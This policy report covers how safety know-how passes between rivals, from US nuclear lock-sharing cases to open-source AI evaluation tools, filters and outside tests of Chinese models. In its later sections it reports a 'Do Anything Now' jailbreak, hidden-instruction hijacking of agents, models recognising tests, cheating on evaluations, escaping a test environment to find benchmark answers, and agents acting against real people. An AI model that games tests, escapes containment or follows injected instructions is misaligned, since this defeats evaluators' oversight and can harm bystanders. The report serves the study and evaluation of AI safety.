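A transfer may not happen even when it is in everyone's interest. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with its rivals. He argues that whether a transfer happens depends on how complex the technology is and whether the two countries' engineers already work together.

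An engineer in another country can build a simple device from a written description, even if he has never met the person who wrote it. A complex device depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to fit it to a particular weapon, how to test it, and which faults to look for.

Trust also matters more when the safety technology is complex. An engineer explaining a complex safety system has to discuss the weapon it protects, and the recipient has to discuss its own weapon to ask useful questions. Either side might reveal a design secret or a weakness that the other could exploit. Engineers who have dealt with each other for years have a better idea of what they can discuss and whether their counterparts will respect the limits. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), sharing the more complex technologies takes both robust technical cooperation and a high degree of trust.

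Ding's theory predicts that simple safety technology can move between rivals who barely know each other, while complex technology moves only where working relationships already exist. A government that waits until it is alarmed to build those relationships may be too late.

### Four attempts to share nuclear safety technology

Ding tests this on four cases, which all have the United States as the giver.

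| Recipient | Technology | Contact between weapons scientists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Early coded locks, simple | Very little | The United States shared the basic design |
| China, 1990–99 | Modern locks and warhead safety, complex | Limited | No transfer |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Modern locks, complex | Almost none | No transfer of the locks |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Warhead safety and security, complex | Extensive | A long-running exchange |

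The coded locks are permissive action links, which stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States developed them around 1960, when it had many weapons at bases in Europe and worried about who might get hold of them. The early ones were electromechanical, and an official could explain the idea without describing the warhead. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, did so in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear about them. Bucknall and colleagues, who cite Ding on this case, say the sharing worked because both sides saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war and because the early locks were simple.

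By the 1990s, engineers had built the locks deep into the warhead, where they interacted with the parts that arm it, so it was hard to explain the lock without explaining the weapon. China was interested in American help with weapons safety but did not get it. RAND, which draws on the same history, concludes that a lack of earlier engagement hindered sharing even though circumstances tended to favour it.

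Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials had reason to worry that terrorists might obtain one. They gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its nuclear sites, but not the coded locks. American and Pakistani weapons scientists had almost never worked together, and Pakistani officials reportedly feared that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon. Bucknall and colleagues worry about similar backdoors in shared AI software.

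Cooperation went furthest with Russia. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons laboratories ran short of money, and the United States worried about accidents and theft. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories, and in December 1994 their governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement. Under the agreement, the scientists worked on how to keep warheads safe in accidents, store nuclear material securely, and monitor dismantlement. They agreed on security rules beforehand and mostly discussed methods and procedures rather than the designs of particular warheads.

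### How far the cases support the theory

All four results fit Ding's prediction, but four cases are very few, and a much simpler explanation fits them too. The United States shared with Moscow both times but refused China and Pakistan, and only Moscow had an arsenal that could have destroyed the United States by accident. RAND's point that circumstances also favoured sharing with China and Pakistan weakens this explanation, but how strongly they favoured it is largely a matter of judgement.

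Other differences also made cooperation easier with Russia than with Pakistan. Russia's laboratories needed money, which the United States was paying. American lawyers could argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping new countries acquire nuclear weapons, ruled out sharing the locks with Pakistan. Close contact between scientists may also partly result from governments' willingness to share, since weapons scientists cannot visit a rival's laboratories unless both governments let them.

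The United States is the giver in every case, so the cases cannot show whether a less secretive or less powerful country would have acted the same way. They are also better evidence about sharing than about adoption. Soviet weapons later had coded locks, but Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep tight control of the weapons, and nobody has shown that they added the locks because of the American information. In the Russian case, the meetings and joint projects are well documented, but any changes Russia made inside its warheads are secret.

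The most useful check on the theory comes from Siegfried Hecker, who was involved in the Chinese case and from 1986 to 1997 directed Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes contacts that began well before Ding's starting date of 1990. A Chinese scientific delegation visited Los Alamos in July 1978. A few years later Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. His hosts asked for help with coded locks, and he passed the request on to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal argument was also weaker than in Pakistan's case, because the treaty bans assistance to prevent new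 nuclear powers from emerging, and it recognises China as an existing one.

In June 1988 five senior Chinese weapons scientists visited Los Alamos, including Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb. The same year, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment. Contact between weapons scientists began at about the same time with both countries, so how long it had lasted can't explain why the United States had a warhead safety agreement with Russia by the end of 1994 and nothing similar with China.

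Hecker says the US government was the obstacle to working with China on warhead safety. After visits in 1994, he and his colleagues concluded that China relied on careful handling to keep its warheads safe because the designs lacked important protections. For example, an accidental explosion at a single point in the weapon could apparently have caused a nuclear blast. The Chinese scientists were particularly interested in working on this, and Hecker recommended it as one of four areas for cooperation. The State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and safeguards, and officials from six agencies supervised it. The Los Alamos scientists could not follow up on the research they had discussed, and they lost the close relationships they had built.

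Hecker's account supports Ding's view that trust grows through working together, but it also suggests that permission was harder to get than contact. The engineers on both sides were willing to continue but lacked permission. Hecker writes that most of Washington was worried about espionage and about China's possible links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. By 1994 the Los Alamos team thought that Russia might already have helped China with coded locks, so an American refusal to share does not prove that China went without them.

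### What did get through to China

China's civilian nuclear programme shows what longer contact could achieve. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, and American laboratories began to train its scientists in safeguards, the measuring and record-keeping that make it hard to remove nuclear material unnoticed. Some came for courses, but by July 1994 five had completed extended visits to Los Alamos or Brookhaven. According to Hecker, these five formed the foundation of China's safeguards system and set up the accounting of nuclear material at its first two nuclear power plants. Their leader, Sun Zuxun, had spent a year at Los Alamos as a visiting physicist.

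It took the two countries fourteen years from the first training to hold a joint demonstration of a complete system for protecting nuclear material, which they did in June 1998 at a civilian institute in Beijing. This is roughly what Ding's theory predicts for a complex technology, since an accounting system has many interdependent parts and somebody has to know how to run all of them. But safeguards were also what Washington was most willing to share, so this case can't fully separate the effect of contact from the effect of permission either.

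Contact also persuaded Chinese experts that nuclear terrorism was a problem for their country. When Hecker raised it with his Chinese colleagues in 2004, they told him it was not a problem in China. They had changed their minds after several visits and workshops, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved physical protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. A written warning would probably have had less effect, though the approaching Olympics must have helped too.

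Hecker championed the programme, so he is not a neutral witness. He believes the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but admits that Americans do not know how much the weapons complex adopted. His evidence on the civilian sites is better, because he found lax or non-existent security at one institute in 1994 and saw dramatic improvement over some 40 later visits. China was also getting richer and taking part in international nuclear bodies during those years, so security would presumably have improved somewhat without the programme.

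The exchanges also strengthened China in a way that a list of forbidden topics would not have prevented. Hecker thinks Chinese weapons scientists were more interested in how American laboratories did research than in specific weapons information. They saw how Americans trained young scientists and checked computer models against experiments. China later rebuilt its weapons institutes along similar lines, drawing partly on open literature and partly on scientists who had studied in the West. An AI company that invites foreign engineers to see how it tests its models should expect them to learn how it organises the rest of its work too.

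### The Cox Report and the end of laboratory contact

The exchange between weapons laboratories ended in 1999, after a scandal over alleged Chinese spying. In 1998 a House committee under Christopher Cox was investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. It widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories because a Chinese informant had revealed in 1995 that China had detailed information about an advanced American warhead, the W88. The committee's report accused China of stealing warhead designs. According to Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, the committee also alleged that China had used the laboratory exchange to gather intelligence.

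Some of the concern was justified. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also asked for a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts because they might be valuable for safety. Hecker says the government and Congress ignored this advice. American agencies strongly discouraged contact, and China's weapons institutes suspended it.

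The report had also humiliated the Chinese scientists. Their friends and relatives began to believe that the scientists had stolen their achievements. When the two sides tried to resume the exchange a few years later, a Chinese general asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The American official in charge of the laboratories could get his government to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration sent the letter.

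China's weapons scientists had been working with Russian laboratories since the early 1990s, and they continued after contact with the Americans was cut off. Hecker reports that the Russian sources describe a lot of weapons-related science and very little discussion of safety, security or the control of nuclear material. So the end of the American exchange left the Chinese without the partner that cared most about those subjects, and the United States without one of its few sources of information about the Chinese programme. Three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 had been associated with intelligence analysis, and the Chinese knew it.

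Contact through universities survived better. John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist, kept his relationships with Chinese nuclear organisations throughout, and from 2014 Stanford ran workshops that included scientists from the weapons institutes. According to Brandt and Hecker, the organisers avoided the topic of security equipment because China could by then build whatever it wanted. The workshops instead covered how to define threats, such as how a terrorist might obtain and use radioactive material, and what a security system would have to do about them. This greatly reduced the risk of giving away technology, and both sides still had something to learn about the subject. It is probably a good model for AI, where Chinese developers can also build most things once they decide to.

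Official cooperation lasted longer on the civilian side and produced a large training centre near Beijing. The two governments agreed to create the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security in 2011, and it opened in March 2016 to train people from China and the surrounding region. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that rivalry has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. But the centre remains, and in July 2026 Chinese and American experts met there for two days of unofficial talks, partly about using AI to guard nuclear sites.

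AI starts with an advantage over nuclear weapons because American and Chinese researchers already work together. Bucknall and colleagues found that they write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and that since 2017 China has been the largest foreign partner of American researchers in AI safety. But most of this contact is in universities, while the tacit knowledge about protecting a frontier model is mostly inside companies. The contact is also vulnerable to political pressure. Hecker says that a recent congressional report on the Energy Department's research ties with China sounds alarmingly like the Cox Report.

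### Three items through the screen

Suppose an American laboratory is considering three offers to a Chinese developer: a refusal benchmark, a set of hazardous biology questions, and a method for monitoring AI agents. The table applies the two questions to each offer.

| | Usable from a file or document | Needs people working together |
|---|---|---|
| **Little risk in sharing** | Publish it | Publish it and arrange joint work |
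| **Serious risk in sharing** | Keep it, but share results or general methods | Begin with a less sensitive problem |

A refusal benchmark is a list of harmful requests with a rule for scoring whether a model declines them. The requests contain no answers, so they teach a model nothing dangerous, and a developer that uses them to improve its score gets a model that refuses more. Someone who strips a model's safeguards could use the list to check the result, but could easily write their own. The main problem is that a developer might train its model on the exact requests, which would raise the score without making the model much safer. The laboratory can address this by withholding some requests for later tests.

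The benchmark is also easy to use in other countries. An engineer can download it and run it the same day, although someone who knows the language and local slang should check a Chinese version. The laboratory should publish it, which doesn't require an existing relationship with the developer. Developers would have plenty of use for it, because few models in Concordia's monitoring reliably refused harmful biology requests.

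The hazardous biology questions are different because they come with correct answers, which a developer could use to train a model and a malicious reader could study. They test whether a model knows how to solve the practical problems that stop most people from making a biological weapon. Even the choice of questions shows which steps American experts consider hardest. The file would be as easy to send as the refusal benchmark, which in this case is a reason for caution.

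The laboratory should keep the questions private and share less sensitive information, such as how to recruit experts, write questions and set a score above which a developer should add safeguards. The Chinese developer could then write its own questions with Chinese biologists. If the model has open weights, the laboratory can also download it, run the test itself and tell the developer the result. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure testing environments that keep the test data private, which might eventually let the laboratory test closed models without revealing its questions. Interpreting a score still takes some tacit knowledge, because a low score may only mean that the testers did not know how to get the model to perform at its best. The two sides could practise this on a harmless subject, such as undergraduate chemistry.

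The monitoring method uses a second AI model to read what an agent is doing and alert a person when something looks wrong. It does not make the agent more capable, and Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperation on evaluating such systems avoids most of the risks of evaluating models directly. But the method could encourage the developer to give its agents more freedom, so the seatbelt worry applies. The laboratory should withhold its own monitor's exact instructions and alarm thresholds, because these details would help an attacker avoid setting it off. It can reasonably publish the general design and some example code.

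Publication alone would probably achieve little here. The developer has to connect the monitor to its own systems, decide how many false alarms its staff can handle, and work out what a person should do when an alarm goes off at night. Engineers learn most of that by running a monitor and making mistakes with it. They would need to work with people who have run one before and show those people parts of their own systems, which a Chinese company may be as reluctant to do as an American one. The two teams could start by building a monitor for an older open-weight model that neither company uses in its products. They could then inject some bad behaviour and compare which alarms each team missed. Each company could then adapt the monitor to its own agents in private.

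## Releasing safety tools as open source

Open-source release means publishing code or model weights for others to use and change. A laboratory that puts a refusal benchmark online makes it available to every developer at once, including those that ignore questionnaires and would never host a visitor, and developers can try it without telling anyone. This makes open-source release the easiest non-coercive channel. It mainly helps developers that want to test or protect their models but lack the means.

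### Evaluation software, benchmarks and filter models

Evaluation software runs tests on a model and records the results. The best-known example is Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released in May 2024. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Inspect has more than 240 code contributors and a companion collection of over 200 ready-made tests. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation also released Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot) in May 2024. Project Moonshot combines benchmarks with tools for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, which looks for behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests.

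Many benchmarks are just files of questions and scoring rules, so a developer can use one without adopting anyone's software.

A filter model is a classifier like the ones Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests and answers. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are free to download. A filter is itself a safeguard, whereas a developer that runs tests with Inspect still has to fix any weakness it finds.

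### How an Inspect test works

Suppose an engineer wants to know how often a new model refuses harmful requests. UK AISI's *Inspect* describes the parts of such a test:

1. The dataset is a table. One column holds the requests and another says what a good answer looks like, for example "declines and gives none of the steps".
2. The solver gets an answer out of the model. The simplest solver sends the request and collects the reply. Others hold a longer conversation, ask the model to criticise its own answer, or let it use tools.
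3. The scorer grades each answer. It can compare the text directly if the right answer is one word, but refusals come in many wordings, so a second model usually grades them.
4. The log records what happened, so the engineer can read the failures and a colleague can check the grades.

One command runs the whole test, and changing the model's name in that command repeats it on another model. Inspect can also test open-weight models on the engineer's own computers. The developer still has to make the difficult choices, though. If the grading model counts "I can't help, but the general idea is..." as a refusal, the score will make the tested model look safer than it is.

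Petri replaces the fixed list of requests with a conversation. The tester writes a short "seed instruction" describing a situation, and an auditor model plays the user, invents tools for the tested model to use, and can go back and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript. This allows more testing than most safety teams could do by hand. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each tried 181 seeds on every tested model and three judge models graded each conversation, which gave 362 conversations and 1,086 scores per tested model.

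### How Qwen3Guard screens a conversation

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete messages and another that checks an answer while the main model is still writing it.

The first version of the filter receives a user's request and a list of harm categories, such as violence, self-harm and personal data. It labels the request safe, controversial or unsafe and names the category. The operator decides what to do with the label. In strict mode a controversial request counts as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts as safe. If the request goes through, the main model answers, and the filter checks the answer in the same way. The second version lets the operator cut off a harmful answer partway through, with a modest loss of accuracy.

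The team gave the middle label, "controversial", to examples that two filters labelled differently. It split its training examples in half, trained a strict filter and a lenient one on the first half, and used both to label the second. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

Alibaba reports that the largest filter has an average F1 score of 90.0 out of 100 on seven English tests of harmful requests, compared with 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. F1 rises when a filter catches more harmful requests and falls when it raises more false alarms. But Alibaba used whichever mode did better on each test, and an operator has to pick a mode without knowing which requests will come. Using either mode throughout lowers the average to about 86, which is still far ahead of Llama Guard 4 but level with WildGuard, an older American filter.

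Developers who adopt a safety filter also adopt its maker's definition of harm. One of Qwen3Guard's categories is "politically sensitive topics", which its technical report defines as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. A newspaper in Seoul might not want a Chinese company's model to flag claims about Chinese history as false. The newspaper could ignore that label, since the filter gives the category whenever it flags something.

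Alibaba also used the filter's ratings as a reward during training, and the model became substantially safer while staying about as helpful. This is useful to open-weight developers because a downloaded model keeps the effects of its training but doesn't include the filter.

### What the releaser has to decide

A permissive licence lets a company use, change and sell a tool without asking permission. The package listing *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (UK AISI, 2026) gives Inspect's licence as MIT, and *Petri at a glance* (The Rundown AI) gives the same licence for Petri. Qwen3Guard uses the similar Apache 2.0 licence. Excluding certain countries or uses would mostly deter companies that take licence terms seriously, and those are not the companies to worry about.

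Adapting safety tools to other languages takes extra work. In 2026 Singapore's AI safety institute brought together people from 14 countries to test AI applications for data leaks in English and regional languages. They found inadequate protection across languages, according to the institute's page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Translating an English test is not enough, because a literal translation can sound odd or change how dangerous a request is. *CSSBench* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark for small models, shows a better way. It includes harmless requests that look harmful, to catch models that refuse too much. To create them, the researchers started with a few examples inspired by XSTest, an English benchmark, and used a model to generate Chinese ones. People then removed any that sounded unnatural or had become unsafe.

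Developers must also be able to access the tools. China has blocked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, since 2023. Qwen offers Qwen3Guard on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, Alibaba's own site, and foreign developers could release their tools on both sites too. Access to the models a tool uses can also be a problem. Anthropic ran Petri with Claude, GPT and Gemini models as auditors and judges, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in mainland China. Chinese developers can substitute other models, but their scores are then no longer comparable with Anthropic's.

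Good instructions can matter as much as the code. UK AISI found that teams kept building the same supporting infrastructure from scratch, such as places to run untrusted code and ways to control spending on models, so in June 2026 it published a playbook covering it. Tools also need maintenance as models change, and foreign users have to trust the maintainer. Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see Petri's results as neutral. A Chinese developer may not see an American non-profit as entirely neutral, but a non-profit is easier to accept than a competitor.

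Finally, the releaser has to withhold anything that fails the two-question screen and reserve some of the test items for later checks.

### Who uses the tools abroad

Foreign developers use public benchmarks. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, it reported results on several, including XSTest and HarmBench, a set of harmful requests compiled by American researchers. Alibaba tested Qwen3Guard on HarmBench and on test sets from OpenAI and Nvidia. In Abu Dhabi, the developers of K2-V2 tested their model on 72 safety datasets, almost certainly including some written by others, using about 200 questions from each. *K2-V2* (2025) gives safety rates above 95 per cent in most categories, which is reassuring but leaves little room to show whether the next model is better.

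South Korea's SK Telecom wrote its own test, with 224 Korean prompts, most of them conversations that build up to a harmful request over several messages. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) puts the attack success rate at 12.1 per cent when the model answered directly and 33.9 per cent when it reasoned first. The direct-answer figure for the company's previous model was 59.4 per cent. SK Telecom used GPT-5 to judge the answers, so its foreign help came from a commercial product, not a free tool.

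There is much less evidence that foreign developers use evaluation software. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) cites Inspect, so its researchers at least knew about it. Inspect's documentation explains how to test Mistral's models, but this isn't evidence that Mistral does so. The users that UK AISI names are Apollo Research and METR, which test other people's models. Apollo gave up its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect. This use by outside testers is roughly what the institute set out to achieve. At the launch, as UKAuthority reported, its chair Ian Hogarth hoped that Inspect would be a building block for "AI safety institutes, research organisations and academia", but he didn't mention companies.

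Outsiders have also used free tests on Chinese models. In June 2026 Neo Research, the Singapore laboratory that studied test awareness, adapted a test from Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where someone threatens its goals or continued operation. It ran the test on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). This produced useful information about the models, but it was not a change in the companies' own practice, so it would be wrong to count them as users of Anthropic's test.

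Safety tools also spread from China to other countries. Mozilla.ai, an American company, supports Alibaba's filter in its any-guardrail software, according to the documentation page *Qwen3Guard*. *CSSBench* used the same filter to judge answers. Alibaba has a commercial reason to give the filter away, since it also sells a cloud filtering service built on the technology.

Chinese developers can also choose from domestic tests. According to ChinAI, the state-backed tester CAICT gives certificates to companies that register for assessment. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities had started building another benchmark by July. A certificate from a body close to the regulator is worth more to a Chinese company than a good score on a British test. A foreign institute might therefore achieve more by getting a good test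 into CAICT's benchmark than by persuading developers to download it. However, CAICT has usually published its results without naming the companies, and *AI Safety in China #26* notes that CAICT's plans for early 2026 covered only some of the frontier risks in its benchmark.

### Free certificates and encrypted web traffic

Let's Encrypt is probably the most successful free security service on the internet. A website needs a certificate before a browser will set up a trusted encrypted connection, and until the mid-2010s most owners paid for one and installed it by hand. Let's Encrypt, which an American non-profit opened to the public in December 2015, issues certificates for free. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the address, installs the certificate and renews it every few months.

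About 39 per cent of page loads in the Firefox browser used encryption when Let's Encrypt opened. The share reached about half in January 2017 and 81 per cent in February 2020. By then Let's Encrypt served nearly 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and a budget of about $3.35 million a year.

Let's Encrypt removed the work of getting certificates as well as the cost, and hosting companies could switch on encryption for all their customers at once. Price alone can't explain its impact, because StartCom, an Israeli company, had offered free certificates for years with far less effect. StartCom's customers had to apply for certificates and install them by hand.

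Website owners also had growing reasons to switch. In 2014, Google began to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in search results. In January 2017, it began labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure" in its Chrome browser if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. The encrypted share rose by just under one percentage point a month both before and after January 2017, so there is no sign that the warnings sped up the change. They may still have prevented a slowdown, because the owners who found it easiest to switch had presumably done so first.

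Large and small sites also differ in ways the overall figure doesn't show. Google reported in October 2017 that the encrypted share of Chrome traffic in Japan had risen from 31 to 55 per cent in a year, and credited large sites such as Rakuten and Yahoo Japan. Those companies could always afford certificates, so they must have adopted encryption for some reason other than a lower price. For a small shop's website, free and automatic certificates were probably the deciding factor.

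Frontier developers such as Alibaba can pay for evaluation software or write their own, so free tools are unlikely to determine whether they test their models. Free tools should matter more to university laboratories and small companies, including many of those that adapt open-weight models for local languages.

### Free screening of DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous viruses and toxins. If something matches, an employee investigates the customer before the company ships anything. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have done this voluntarily since 2009. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

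Two organisations now offer free software that screens DNA orders for hazards. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, uses encryption so that it never sees customers' orders and DNA companies never see the list of hazards. In 2024 its developers reported a trial on 67 million base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from companies in the United States, Europe and China. IBBIS, a Geneva organisation that grew out of NTI's work on biology, offers a program that companies run on their own computers.

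Free software removes only part of the cost of screening, though. The company still needs someone qualified to investigate the matches, and it may delay honest customers or lose a sale to a competitor that doesn't screen.

A 2023 experiment showed that screening was weak. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. The team included Kevin Esvelt, a founder of SecureDNA, who had an interest in showing that existing methods were inadequate. The experiment took place before IBBIS opened in February 2024, so it is a baseline and can't show that free software failed.

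A US policy was supposed to add a stronger incentive by requiring researchers with federal money to buy DNA from companies that screen orders, starting in April 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. That was a lost opportunity to compare free software alone with free software plus a reason to use it. Nobody seems to publish the share of DNA orders that companies screen, so there are no figures like those for Firefox to show whether free software is enough. The economics suggest that it isn't, because a company that screens bears the cost while everyone else gets most of the benefit. The costs and benefits of much AI safety testing are divided in the same way.

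DNA screening offers a good model for withholding dangerous details. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that screening programs could miss toxins redesigned with AI, and that updated programs caught most of them. They published the general finding, while the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) gives the sensitive data only to people it has approved.

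### How a release fails

The most common failure is probably that people download a tool but never use it when deciding whether to release a model. Download counts don't show this. A team whose automated system reinstalls Inspect 20 times a day adds 7,300 downloads a year, while a hundred engineers who install it from a company's internal copy may add only one. The failure shows up in model reports that contain no results from the tool.

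Making safety tools free also does not guarantee that developers will fix known problems. Neo Research tried "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old prompt that tells a model to ignore its safety training. Constantin reports that it worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro but not on Kimi K2.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max. All three companies could have tested for this well-known attack at almost no cost. When an old attack still works on a new model, the developer probably did not lack the knowledge or tools to prevent it.

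Published tests also become less useful as models learn to recognise them. On Neo Research's measure of test awareness, Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 39 per cent and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 17 per cent, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 per cent. Constantin infers from the scores that the models also changed their answers, but Chow reports only that awareness could let them do so. The researchers attribute V4 Pro's low score to weaker reasoning, so outsiders will probably learn less from the test as DeepSeek's models get better at reasoning.

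This failure sometimes shows in the model's written reasoning, but a better check is to run the same test in a more realistic form and see whether the behaviour changes. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote unrealistic scenarios and added a checker that made the auditor redo implausible messages, which together cut test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 per cent. But some models also misbehaved less because the temptation was now so well hidden that they missed it. Petri's third version has an add-on that uses a product's real instructions and surrounding software. Outsiders rarely have those, so a foreign developer could run a more realistic test on its own model than Neo Research could.

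A developer can also train its model on the public test, deliberately or because the questions end up in its training data. A sign of this is that the model scores much higher on the published questions than on similar ones the releaser kept private.

Some tools make models more useful as well as safer. Inspect's ready-made tests cover coding and reasoning, and UK AISI's playbook explains how to run the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. The strongest developers already know how to do that and gain little from the playbook, but a weaker developer could use it to build better products without testing for danger at all. That developer's reports would then include many capability scores from the free tools but no safety results.

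### Measuring adoption

The share of page loads that were encrypted was a better measure for Let's Encrypt than the number of certificates it issued, because the share accounted for sites that had not switched to encryption. The equivalent for AI safety tools is the share of new models with a safety result at launch. SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases comes closest to this, although many of those models came out before Inspect existed.

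For a single developer, some evidence is much stronger than the rest:

| Evidence | What it suggests | What could be wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from the developer's country | Someone may have tried the tool | Automated systems inflate the count and internal copies hide users |
| A citation in a technical report | The researchers know about the tool | They may never have run it |
| A bug report or code from an employee | Someone at the company has run it | It may be a personal project |
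| A score with the model's name, tool version and settings | The company tested that model | It may have left out worse results or tested after launch |
| A complete log from before launch | The result came in time to affect the release | Managers may have ignored it |
| The same test on the next model | The practice lasted | The company may have trained for the test |

Whoever releases a tool can usually get the first four without asking the developer for anything. Getting the log requires some cooperation, but much less than a visit does, and a developer that already publishes its scores may agree to share the log.

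## Testing foreign models and publishing the results

A developer that downloads a free safety test can keep the score to itself or never run the test. Outsiders can run the test on the developer's models instead and publish the results. They don't need permission to test an open-weight model, so they can do this even if its developer ignores every other approach.

An institute can test a foreign model independently or jointly with institutes in other countries. The most important government bodies for this work are UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls and the Entity List, so a Chinese company has reason to see a CAISI report as more than a scientific document.

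### Running a test from outside

A tester that can download a model's weights and run them on its own computers can keep its questions secret and be sure that the model stays the same throughout the test. If the weights have not been released, the tester usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them or change the model partway through.

The tester also has to decide whether to run capability tests, safeguard tests, or both. As with Concordia's two scores, the safeguard results are the better guide to the developer's safety practice.

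The tester then has to get the model to perform at its best, which evaluators call elicitation. UK AISI found that letting AI agents use more computing power changes which tasks they can solve, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the computing limit. Models can also score too high by cheating, which UK AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online. Poor containment can also put people outside the test at risk. During one routine test of hacking ability, UK AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations.

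Before publishing, the tester should send its findings to the developer, which can correct errors in them and fix some of the faults in the model. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software usually do this, and UK AISI has looked at adapting the practice to AI safeguards. Sending the findings early is most important before an open-weight release, while the developer can still fix the model.

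The published report should identify the exact model and give the settings, the number of attempts and the margin of error, but leave out working attacks. The last step is to repeat the test on the developer's next model, partly with tasks the tester has kept private, to find out whether anything changed.

### American tests of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own servers. Two of the results concerned safety.

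To test for hijacking, CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details. CAISI also tested for misuse. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

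Testing the bare weights was the right way to measure the danger from an open-weight model, because anyone can run it without filters. It is not a good measure of how well DeepSeek protects users of its own app, where the company can add them. The hijacking result is probably more useful for changing practice, because hijacking affects honest customers. A company that wants an AI agent to read its email has a strong reason to care whether a stranger's message can take over the agent.

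CAISI's next evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on November 6, 2025. CAISI described it as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. The table gives some of the scores as percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | Subject | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 50.5 | 36.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
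| Cybench | Hacking | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 56.2 | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| GPQA | Science | 83.8 | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 93.1 | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.2 |

Moonshot's model did better than DeepSeek's on only one of the two hacking tests, which shows the risk of relying on one benchmark. CAISI also measured censorship. In Chinese, the model's answers matched about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 per cent in English. CAISI counted downloads too, and in the first month the model had only a tenth as many as DeepSeek's R1. But CAISI reported no test of whether the model refused harmful requests or resisted hijacking, so Moonshot could use the evaluation to compare its product with others but not to improve its safeguards.

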